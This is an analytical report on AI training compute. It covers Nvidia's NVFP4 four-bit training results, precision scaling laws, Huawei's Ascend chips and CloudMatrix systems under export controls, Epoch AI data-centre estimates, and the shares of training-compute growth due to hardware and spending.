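Nvidia tested NVFP4 in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. Nvidia pretrained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, mostly weights) on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model pretrained in FP8.

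Only part of the NVFP4 model used four bits. When the team used FP4 for every linear layer (the layers that multiply data by large matrices of weights), training diverged, meaning the model got worse instead of better. They therefore left 16% of these layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the model, and used 16 or 32 bits for attention. They also kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 because a typical update is too small to change a 4-bit number.

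Three other measures helped:

- The team used stochastic rounding for gradients only. Using it for weights or for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, made a smaller model diverge.
- They scaled weights in blocks of 16 by 16. The forward pass reads a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass along its columns, so with one-dimensional blocks the same weight could have two different rounded values.
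- They spread unusually large values over their neighbours before calculating the changes to the weights. For example, an 8 followed by fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers that are each 2 or −2, which suit a shared scale much better. The mathematics of the multiplication then cancels the mixing.

The main measure of success was loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. For most of the run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's. The gap grew to slightly over 1.5% near the end, when the team gradually reduced the size of the weight updates, as is usual in training. The benchmark scores were close:

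| Benchmark | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| HumanEval+, coding | 59.9% | 57.4% |
| MBPP+, coding | 59.1% | 55.9% |

NVFP4 probably didn't make the model better at school mathematics, so differences of about three points may be noise. Nvidia suspects the coding scores are noisy too, though NVFP4 did worse on both coding tests.

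Most of the loss gap came from the forward pass. When the team switched only that pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. That put about 6% of the run's computation in higher precision. Switching both passes to BF16 closed the gap.

The study concerned accuracy and did not measure how much time NVFP4 saved. The exceptions limit the saving. Suppose 15% of the work in linear layers stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast:

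1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85/4) ≈ 2.8

The FP8 model also kept about 5% of its layers in BF16, so the same formula gives it a speedup of 1.9×. Moving from FP8 to NVFP4 would then speed up the linear layers by about 1.45× rather than 2×, and the rest of the model hardly at all.

### Larger models in 2026

Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for much larger models. According to Nvidia's training guide *Stage 0*, the company trained Nemotron 3 Super in NVFP4 for all 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about nine times the compute of the 12-billion-parameter test, but somewhat below the 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP that Nvidia gave in 2025 for frontier models.

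A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. This method may understate the gap, because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4. The last comparison is also hard to interpret, because training began to diverge in both versions and the gap shrank almost to zero as it did.

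The full run diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, at about 8 trillion tokens, to adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Going back to FP32 fixed it. Nvidia never found the cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that FP4 was not the direct cause, although the model had already learned its weights in FP4. Nvidia got past the problem by returning to an earlier copy of the model, reducing the size of the updates sooner and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

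Better methods have narrowed the gap on smaller models, where a full BF16 comparison is practical. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was within 1.2% of BF16 for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and within 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used FP4. The ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on, so short experiments are a poor guide to which format will work in a large training run.

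Developers also get much less than the peak speedup. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and reports that the whole process was only about 20% faster than in BF16. The matrix units are at least four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. If everything else took as long as before, the multiplications moved to FP4 would have accounted for only 22% of the original training time. They probably accounted for more, and the extra work of scaling and rounding cancelled some of the gain. Large models would probably gain more because they spend more of their time on big multiplications.

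DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in 2024, is the best-known leading model trained in FP8. Many developers do not disclose their formats, and Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would become standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might follow later. But the first models trained in a new format tend to be among the largest, so some leading developers may already be ahead of this schedule.

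### How much an operation teaches

A 4-bit operation adds as much to a model's training compute as a 32-bit operation. But rounding numbers to fewer bits can make an operation less useful for learning, and researchers have tried to measure by how much.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, pretrained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The team varied the precision of weights, activations and the stored results that attention uses, both separately and together. They found that lower precision affected loss much as a smaller model would:

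N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

Here N is the actual number of parameters and N_eff the effective number. P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bits used for weights, activations and attention, and each γ is a fitted constant that measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. The team put N_eff into a standard formula for loss, where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are also fitted constants:

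loss = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E

They assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits. Fewer bits then buy a larger model or more data, but each parameter counts for less. Since the fit sets α equal to β, the best precision is the one with the most effective parameters per bit. Their constants, including small offsets that the formula above omits, give the following:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Operations for the same cost | Effective compute |
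|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99% | 1× | 0.99× |
| 8 | 83% | 2× | 1.66× |
| 7 | 74% | 2.3× | 1.69× |
| 6 | 61% | 2.7× | 1.63× |
| 4 | 19% | 4× | 0.76× |

The team reported that the optimum is 7–8 bits and that training in 4 bits would be worse than training in 16. This conclusion was reasonable for the methods they tested. But activations cause most of the loss at 4 bits, and the team used a single scale for each array of activations, so one very large value could ruin the precision of all the others. Block scaling was designed to address this problem. The team also used integers and rounded only in the forward pass, and they cautioned that the fitted values would not apply to other set-ups.

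Later studies revised the estimate of the best precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the 2024 formula predicted results poorly at low precision, and modelled exponent bits, significand bits and block size separately. *QuEST* (2025) used better rounding and found that 4 bits gave the best trade-off, slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than higher precisions. The best precision therefore depends heavily on the rounding method.

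Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, separated two ways in which rounding makes operations less useful. In the forward pass, it blurs the function the model computes, as if the model had fewer parameters. In the backward pass, it distorts the gradients, so the model needs more data to learn the same thing. Their formula multiplies N by a parameter efficiency and D by a data efficiency, each between 0 and 1. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute is:

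6 × N × D × parameter efficiency × data efficiency

If the efficiencies were 0.8 and 0.9, for example, a format that doubled the speed would multiply effective compute by only 1.44. The team concluded that 4-bit training could beat 8-bit training for models like Llama 3. They fitted their law to models of at most 200 million parameters, so applying it to models like Llama 3 is a large extrapolation.

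Nvidia's 2025 study allows a rough check on a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, which was also trained on a trillion tokens in each of three formats. The model's loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and 2.5% higher in MXFP4 than in BF16. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model. At that rate, the NVFP4 model would need about 60% more tokens to match BF16, and probably more, since additional data helps less and less. Training on 1.6 times as many tokens would reduce the 2.8× speedup of the linear layers to about 1.75×, slightly worse than the 1.9× that FP8 offers with little loss of accuracy.

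With Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss gap of 0.4%, training needs only 13% more tokens by the same calculation, which leaves a gain of about 2.4×. Extra data is also a less efficient way to make up for rounding than a larger model or a short final stage in BF16. So 4-bit training probably beats 8-bit training now, but by about 30% in the linear layers instead of the 100% that peak speeds suggest. For a run that is only 20% faster than in BF16, as Dory's was, a loss gap of 0.6% would cancel the benefit.

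### The room left below four bits

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and at most two more are possible, since the second would leave a single bit. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that most of the easy gains appear to be gone, with "little or no room to shrink further". Dally is more optimistic and expects formats well below four bits.

The best evidence for Dally's view is that models can be trained with very few bits. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations. But its best results came at about 4 bits, so below that the loss in accuracy outweighed the savings. The method also rounds only in the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of training computation. Castro and colleagues estimate that doubling the speed of the forward pass alone makes training only 1.2 times as fast.

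Much of the other work on very short numbers shortens only the weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), for instance, fits a law for effective parameters to models with low-bit weights. Such models take less memory, so they run faster when memory speed is the limit. Training benefits little, because the chip must multiply those weights by longer activations, and current matrix units need both inputs in the same precision.

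Hardware would also gain less from halving the number of bits again. An FP4 multiplier already combines only four pairs of bits, so most of the remaining work is adding up the products, applying the scales and moving data. The scales also take up a larger share of memory as the numbers shrink. With NVFP4's blocks of 16, going from 4 bits to 2 would cut storage per number from 4.5 bits to 2.5, a 1.8× reduction, and going from 2 bits to 1 would cut it by another 1.7×.

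Developers can still gain from existing formats. A developer who now trains in BF16 could move to FP8 or FP4 on chips that already support them, and better methods might allow FP4 in attention and in the final layers. These changes let developers use more of a chip's advertised speed without requiring smaller transistors, but a developer can make each switch only once.

Nvidia's best AI chips went from 32-bit numbers (FP32) in 2015 to 4-bit numbers (FP4) in 2024, halving the number of bits every three years. Assuming each halving doubled peak speed, this added about 26% a year. At this pace, Nvidia would reach one bit by 2030, before or around the time transistors might stop shrinking.

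## Huawei's Ascend chips under restricted access to new nodes

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, is the closest real example of a company that must make faster chips without free access to smaller transistors. The United States restricted American exports to Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign companies make for Huawei using American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

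Other controls cover the machines for making chips. The newest nodes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can print finer lines than older machines because it uses light of a much shorter wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei now relies on, has to use older deep ultraviolet machines. It splits the pattern of a fine layer across several exposures, which takes longer, costs more and creates more opportunities for defects.

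SMIC's best node in mass production, N+3, has a density of 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the 224 million of N3P, the TSMC node that Nvidia uses for Rubin. TSMC's 3 nm node is about 1.65 times as dense in logic as its 5 nm node, so the 5 nm node should have roughly 136 million. SMIC in 2026 is therefore still behind a node that TSMC began producing in volume in 2020. SMIC's next node, N+4, should be about 20% denser than N+3, and Epoch AI expects nothing denser than a 5 nm equivalent from SMIC this decade. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) conceded that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

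Huawei has also obtained foreign components despite the controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. According to a teardown, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea. The Ascend 950 of 2026 is therefore a better test of what Huawei can do with SMIC.

### From the 910C to the 970

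| | 910C (2025) | 950DT (late 2026) | 960 (2027) | 970 (late 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 7 nm, many dies from TSMC | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+3 | probably SMIC N+4 |
| Compute dies | 2 of about 665 mm² | 2 of about 400 mm² | – | – |
| Shortest floating-point format | FP16 | FP4 | FP4 | FP4 |
| Dense speed in that format, trillion FLOP/s | 780 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Dense FP8, trillion FLOP/s | none | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
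| Memory, GB | 128 | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes/s | 3.2 | 4 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Power per chip, with its share of servers and network | about 1,500 W | about 1,800 W | – | – |

Xu announced the speeds for the last three chips in September 2025, and the nodes and die sizes are Epoch AI's estimates. The power figures are derived from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, and are higher than what the chips alone draw.

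Huawei has since split the 960 into two versions. The 960DT is for training and generating text, and the 960PR is for reading prompts. Huawei will sell the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what observers expected. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) gives 120 million trillion operations per second for a cluster of 15,488 chips. That is about 7,700 trillion per chip, nearly twice the 4,000 trillion in the table.

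From the 910C to the 950, the highest floating-point speed rose 2.6×:

2,000 ÷ 780 ≈ 4 (a quarter of the bits) × 0.6 (silicon area) × 1.07 (everything else)

On a log scale, shorter number formats account for 147% of the performance gain from the Ascend 910C to the 950, smaller dies for −54%, and the node, clock and design together for the remaining 7%. In a fixed format, the 950 is slower than the 910C. Epoch AI rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 in FP16 and the 950 at about half an H100 in FP8.

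Huawei probably shrank the dies because of SMIC's yields. In an illustration by Epoch AI, 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies and 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies. Moving from the 910C's die size to the 950's would then halve the wafer area that Huawei needs for each working square millimetre. The 70% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a company with poor yields might give up speed per chip to make more chips. Some of the speed was also lost because Huawei used part of the 950's smaller dies for circuits that make the chip easier to program, in a style closer to Nvidia's.

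The 970 is a more ambitious chip, planned to be four times as fast as the 950 in both FP8 and FP4. A move to N+4 would supply only 1.2× of that, or 13% on a log scale. The remaining 3.3× has to come from more silicon, a faster clock or better design. If it all came from silicon, the 970 would need about 2,700 square millimetres, slightly more than three dies at the reticle limit. That is not an absurd size for a package, since Nvidia's plan for Rubin Ultra had four such dies. But each 970 would then use 3.3 times as much wafer area as a 950, so a buyer would gain much less in speed per dollar than in speed per chip.

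Comparing the 950 with the H100 gives a rough estimate of how much performance Huawei loses because of its node. The H100's single die has almost the same area as the 950's two dies together, 814 square millimetres against 800, but the H100 is twice as fast in FP8. TSMC's 5 nm node is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the difference on a log scale. The rest comes from the clock, the power budget, the design and perhaps spare circuits that Huawei includes to cope with defects. A better node would also allow a faster clock or lower power, so the node's whole effect is probably more than a quarter.

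Huawei's gap with Nvidia's best chip had been narrowing. Leading Chinese chips were about ten times slower than leading Western ones in 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, but the 910C was only three times slower than the B200. The gap narrowed partly because TSMC made the 910C's dies. The 950, however, is 6.75 times slower in FP4 than the B300, Nvidia's faster Blackwell chip.

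The B300's advantage is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as many FP4 operations per second per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. An older node therefore matters much less to a buyer whose workloads are limited mainly by memory bandwidth, if Huawei can get the memory.

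### The CloudMatrix 384 and an Nvidia rack

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems built with 910C chips by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

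Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the Horinger site runs about 113,000 Ascend chips. The site has 170 megawatts of IT power, which covers servers and networks but not cooling. This implies about 1,500 watts per chip, or about 580 kilowatts for a 384-chip system.

The same calculation for Nvidia uses Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. It has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity and, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 946 megawatts of IT power. If all its chips are Blackwell GPUs, each equal to 2.5 H100s, the site has about 450,000 of them, which works out to about 2,100 watts per GPU and about 150 kilowatts per rack of 72.

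| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia Blackwell rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3× |
| Area of compute dies, mm² | 511,000 | up to 124,000 | 4.1× |
| Dense FP16, trillion FLOP/s | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7× |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes/s | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1× |
| IT power, kilowatts | about 580 | about 150 | 3.9× |
| Dense FP16 per watt, trillion FLOP/s | 0.52 | 1.2 | 0.43× |

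Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as the Nvidia rack, but it needs about four times as much silicon and power. Nvidia therefore gets about 2.3 times as many operations from each watt. This ratio is more reliable than the two power figures, because a data centre usually has more power capacity than its chips draw, which affects both figures in the same direction. The comparison uses FP16, which favours Huawei because the 910C has no FP8 circuits, while the Nvidia rack doubles its speed in FP8 and doubles it again in FP4.

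China's abundant electricity makes this a sensible trade for Huawei, but keeping so many chips busy is difficult. In the CloudMatrix 384, all chips can send data at once at their full speed of 400 billion bytes per second each, compared with 900 billion in the Nvidia rack. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

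Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU Rubin rack from the same period. Based on Nvidia's November 2026 specifications, the SuperPoD has about 6.5 times the rack's FP8 computing power and uses 114 times as many chips.

Huawei falls furthest behind in efficiency. At 1,800 watts per chip, the SuperPoD would draw almost 15 megawatts and perform about 0.56 trillion FP8 operations per second per watt. Nvidia's figures for a Rubin data centre, 2,500 to 3,500 watts per GPU, give 5–7 trillion even though they include cooling, so the gap is roughly tenfold. Part of it reflects Nvidia's decision to widen Rubin's circuits for short numbers. If the 950's FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed, the gap in FP16 would be about fivefold, still about twice the gap between the CloudMatrix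 and Blackwell.

The SuperPoD's chips also can't all communicate at full speed. Huawei groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, with shared switches between the levels. Each chip can send a trillion bytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip may have to wait. A training run on 8,192 chips could therefore achieve a smaller fraction of peak performance than one on 384, unless developers keep most traffic between nearby chips.

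### The data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Horinger estimated the whole site's computing capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye first looked for cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They excluded that zone, which left four finished buildings.

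Epoch AI used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove and thus how much IT equipment it could power. The total was 286 megawatts. Parked cars, water vapour over the cooling towers and coloured blurs from spinning fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI then applied a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the area, which gives the 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

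To estimate which chips were inside, Cottier and Bye matched each building's opening date with Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, which together equal about 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). As a check, they calculated that by August the site would have used 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is plausible for one of the largest AI data centres in China.

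Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by that measure. The uncertainty in Horinger's capacity gives a range of about 3% to 12%, assuming the Colossus 2 figure is exact.

The fourteenfold gap splits into two factors:

14 ≈ 5.6 (IT power) × 2.5 (computing capacity per watt)

On a log scale, about 65% of the gap comes from Colossus 2 having more power and 35% from its chips doing more computation per watt. If Huawei could fill a site with as much power as Colossus 2 with 910C chips, it would have 40% of Colossus 2's capacity instead of 7%. Chip supply makes this hard, because the site would need about 630,000 chips, more than two thirds of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

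The newer chips may not improve efficiency. Epoch AI expects another building to open at Horinger in early 2028, with 950DT chips equal to about 37,000 H100s and 135 megawatts of IT power. It would provide about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 480 for the buildings that use the 910C. This estimate depends on a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and on plans that could change, and it doesn't count the 950DT's FP4 performance. It still suggests that Huawei's switch from TSMC's dies to SMIC's could increase power use more than the small difference in density would imply.

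Huawei's rivals are also still building data centres. Epoch AI found that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would grow about sixfold in the 18 months before the new building at Horinger opens, while Horinger would grow 1.7-fold.

### How far Huawei resembles an industry on a plateau

Huawei would have trouble making many AI chips even with a better node, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. Half will be 950PRs, which use slower memory and are best suited to reading prompts, and only about 240,000 chips will use Chinese HBM. Together, the 1.5 million chips will be equivalent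 to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's equivalent of 23 million.

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone and divided its gap with Nvidia into the supply of usable memory and the computing speed that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM, Nvidia relative to Huawei | 73× | 11× |
| Computing speed per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
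| Total gap | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Log share of memory supply | 81% | 52% |

In 2026, memory accounts for about four fifths of the gap. The rest comes from the node, the design of Nvidia's chips, and how much memory Nvidia chooses to put beside them. A plateau in transistor density would not by itself create a shortage of HBM. Using Huawei's total output to predict how a plateau would affect the world's supply of AI chips would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

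Yields would also be different in a global plateau. SMIC is using old machines near the limit of what they can print, while manufacturers in a global plateau would have years to perfect the last node with the right equipment, so yields would probably rise and prices fall. That node would also be much denser than SMIC's. TSMC plans to reach its A14 node in 2028 or 2029, so if the plateau came in the early 2030s, every chip designer would have access to that node or a better one.

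Huawei lost ground in transistor density from 2020 to 2026, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's best node to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, which means that both would improve at about the same rate. SMIC's N+4 adds about 20% to N+3's density, and TSMC promises just over 20% more logic density for A14 than for N2. This limits the comparison, because Huawei's coming chips will mostly show the effect of staying at half of TSMC's density, not the effect of density that stops growing.

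Huawei plans to respond by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This may be the most useful part of the case because other companies could copy it. For its first phone chip with two partly stacked layers, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Stacking can save power because some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the die. The 41% cut is larger than the 30% that TSMC promises for A14, but Huawei's figure may include other improvements, and a phone chip draws only about 10 watts.

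An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and heat from the buried layer of a stack is hard to remove. Yield is also a problem if the manufacturer bonds untested dies. In Epoch AI's illustration, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies first avoids most of this loss. Stacking also takes about twice as much processed silicon for twice as many transistors, so it doesn't make each transistor cheaper as a good new node does. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, on a much denser node.

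Huawei's progress could also make it look too easy to keep improving chips after transistor scaling plateaus. Huawei went from FP16 to FP4 in a single generation, and it can still move from two medium-sized dies to several large ones. Nvidia already uses FP4 and two dies near the reticle limit, and it plans larger packages before the end of the decade. By the early 2030s, the leading chip designers will have used up many of the gains still available to Huawei.

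## Frontier training runs since 2018 and the share due to spending

Like Huawei, developers who can buy the best chips rely heavily on using more of them. Most of the growth in their training compute has come from more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 among chip speed, number of chips and training time, using models that ranked in the top ten by training compute. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models (bootstrapping) to see how much the results depend on a few models.

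| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The growth rates of chip speed, number of chips and training time multiply to about 3.6× a year, below the direct estimate of 4.17× for training compute. The two differ because developers often disclose only some of these figures, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct estimate.

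The shares depend somewhat on the sample. If it includes only the five largest models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting the sample in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year, probably because the longer period includes more of the move to matrix units. If the other two rates stayed the same, chip speed would account for 33%. Utilization also rose by about 1.1× a year, which would give it a 7% share, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

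*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger systems, the biggest of which had more than 100,000 chips.

### The node's share of training compute

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's thousandfold gain gives the process node 13% of the growth in speed per chip. If the same share applies to the chips in these training runs, new nodes directly supplied about 3.5% of the growth in training compute:

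0.13 × 0.27 ≈ 0.035

If new nodes supplied the whole gain in chip speed, their share would be 27%.

The 3.5% is probably too low, even as a direct share. Nvidia's thousandfold gain is a doubling every year, while the chips in Epoch AI's sample sped up only 1.41× a year. Much of the difference comes from sparsity and 8-bit numbers, which most of these training runs probably did not use. It is fairer to compare the node's own growth rate with the growth in training compute. Dally's factor of 2.5 over ten years is 1.10× a year. Transistor density rose 7.8× from the K20X to the H100, or 1.23× a year.

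| Assumed contribution of the node | Share of growth in chip speed | Share of growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dally's 13% share | 13% | 3.5% |
| Dally's factor, 1.10× a year | 27% | 7% |
| Transistor density, 1.23× a year | 60% | 16% |
| The whole gain in chip speed | 100% | 27% |

At the 8% a year by which TSMC's typical chip density has grown since 2020, the share would be about 6%.

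These shares understate how much training compute depends on new nodes, because a new node also lowers the cost and energy of each operation. If Nvidia had used an older node and put more dies in each package to compensate, chip speed could have grown just as fast, but the same budget and power supply would have supported fewer packages. Epoch AI's method would have counted that loss as slower growth in the number of chips.

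Gains in computation per watt could have a large effect on compute growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024 (3.3× a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3× a year). On a log scale, more power accounted for 70% of the growth in the largest sites, and more computation per watt accounted for 30%. If efficiency had not improved, record computing capacity would have grown only 2.3× a year.

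Epoch AI found that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement.

But very little of this recent improvement came from smaller transistors. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which use a variant of the same 5 nm node as Hopper. By the end of 2025, the GB200 version of Blackwell offered 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB300 offered 2.33 times.

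Profit margins also affect the price of computation. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, provides 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. Google pays its suppliers' costs and margins, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's much higher margin. Competition could therefore keep lowering the price of computation for some time after transistors stopped shrinking, though there is a limit to how far margins can fall.

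### What a training run costs

The chips used for a training run cost far more to buy than the run itself costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million, but that training the model used only $40 million worth of hardware and energy. For the hardware, they counted only the value the chips lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear.

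Across 41 leading models, the cost of a training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9). The factor was about 3 without models trained on Google's chips, whose production costs are uncertain. Chips made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers 29% and networking 17%. Halving chip prices would therefore cut the cost of a run by only about 22%.

Comparing growth in cost with growth in training compute gives the share due to spending:

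log 2.4 ÷ log 4.17 = 0.61

log 3.0 ÷ log 4.17 = 0.77

Longer runs count as spending here, because a run that lasts twice as long uses up about twice as much of the chips' value. Epoch AI's decomposition gives a somewhat higher figure. More chips and longer runs account for 73% of the growth, and rising chip prices add another 11% if they account for 39% of the gain in chip speed, as they did for Nvidia's best chips. Spending therefore accounted for between 60% and 85% of the growth. The remaining 15% to 40% came from everything that made computation cheaper, including new nodes, design, packaging and shorter number formats.

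Cottier and colleagues projected in 2024 that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was consistent with that projection in early 2025. Its main training stage cost around $200 million, according to Epoch AI, close to the roughly $210 million that 2.4-fold annual growth from GPT-4's $40 million would give.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. New methods for training models to reason, applied after pretraining, could make a model perform as well as one with roughly ten times as much pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a chip shortage as another reason for the pause. At the time, SpaceX's Colossus may have been the only single site large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

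Spending on computing can keep rising during a pause in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other development work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's total spending on computing, which includes running models for customers, has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's total has grown threefold a year.

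### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer who wants the best model by a given date can start training now or wait for better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting stops being worthwhile. Suppose that the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, that the developer buys chips at time S, and that the deadline is T. The total computation by the deadline is:

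H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the computation a dollar buys per year at time zero. A later start raises the exponential term but leaves less time. The product is largest when the run lasts exactly 1/g years. With a longer run, postponing the start gains more from better hardware than it loses in training time, so a rival who starts later will overtake it.

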